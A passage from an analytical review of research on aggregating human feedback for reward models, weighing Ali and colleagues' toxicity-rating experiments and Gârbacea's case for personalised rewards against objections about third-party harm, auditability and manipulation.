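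Ali and colleagues conclude that preserving disagreement makes models safer, since keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting. But averaging the ratings also discards disagreement, and it did about as well as keeping them all. Both methods retain information about how strongly people felt, which may be what helped. The reduction fell to 0.198 when a yes-or-no scale replaced the five-point one, which fits this explanation. The amount of data probably matters too, because raters disagreed on about 85% of responses, so requiring full agreement would exclude most of the dataset.

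Training also reduced toxicity less when it had a second aim. Toxicity fell by 0.243 with training on toxicity ratings alone, but by 0.159 when the researchers added ratings of emotional awareness. People had rated about a fifth of the emotionally aware responses as toxic, so the two aims sometimes conflicted. The researchers did not divide the feedback by group in the experiments on disagreement and rating scales, so the results don't show whether majority voting hides some groups' views of safety more than others'.

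### The case for personal preferences, and the objections

Gârbacea argues that a single reward serves an average user who may not exist, and that a person with several minority tastes loses out on each. No way of combining conflicting preferences is neutral, so a developer who averages them is making a choice about values. She cites Arrow's impossibility theorem, which concerns the limits of voting rules, as motivation but accepts that it does not apply directly to reward training. Ali and colleagues' study gives her some support, because agreement on toxicity was low even within groups, at 0.33 to 0.44 on a scale where 1 is perfect. A group's average would therefore describe many of its members poorly.

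Her claim that personalisation helps minorities without any loss to the majority is too strong. In the test with eight simulated users, separate reward models were slightly less accurate than the shared reward for two users in the majority, and the PRISM results show that personalisation can lower accuracy for real people too.

One objection to personalisation is that some choices affect other people. In the email example, the former partner has the most to lose, but the user's reward does not include their preferences. Gârbacea replies that personalisation should cover choices that mainly affect the user, while the rules about harm to others stay universal. This is a good answer for many requests, but preferences about style can also affect safety. If a user who dislikes caveats asks how to clean a bathroom, a shorter answer could omit the warning against mixing bleach with other products,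 which would put the user and anyone else in the house at risk.

Critics also worry that nobody can audit the models if everyone has a different one, and that people will hear only what they already believe. Gârbacea replies that personalised models can follow shared standards while differing in style, and that developers can require them to present a range of views. Aggregated models carry the opposite risk. She cites research in which heavy use of language models led to nearly 70% more essays that stayed neutral on a contested question. To the charge that personal profiles make manipulation easier, she replies that imposing majority preferences on everyone is also manipulation. This argument is less convincing, because a shared model does not need a record of each user's weaknesses. Her proposed safeguards, including collecting less data and letting users delete their profiles, address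 that risk more directly.

Someone must still set the limits. Gârbacea compares this to how legal systems make rules for people with different values, and proposes open deliberation and ways to challenge the result. This process is reasonable, but it brings back the problem of combining preferences, because a universal rule must be the same for people who disagree about it. If developers set the rule by vote, they must choose a voting rule and allow for people strategically misreporting their preferences. If experts set it, their judgements of harm may differ from those of the people the rule is meant to protect. Bounded personalisation leaves fewer questions to settle collectively, but these include the ones on which a wrong answer does the most harm.
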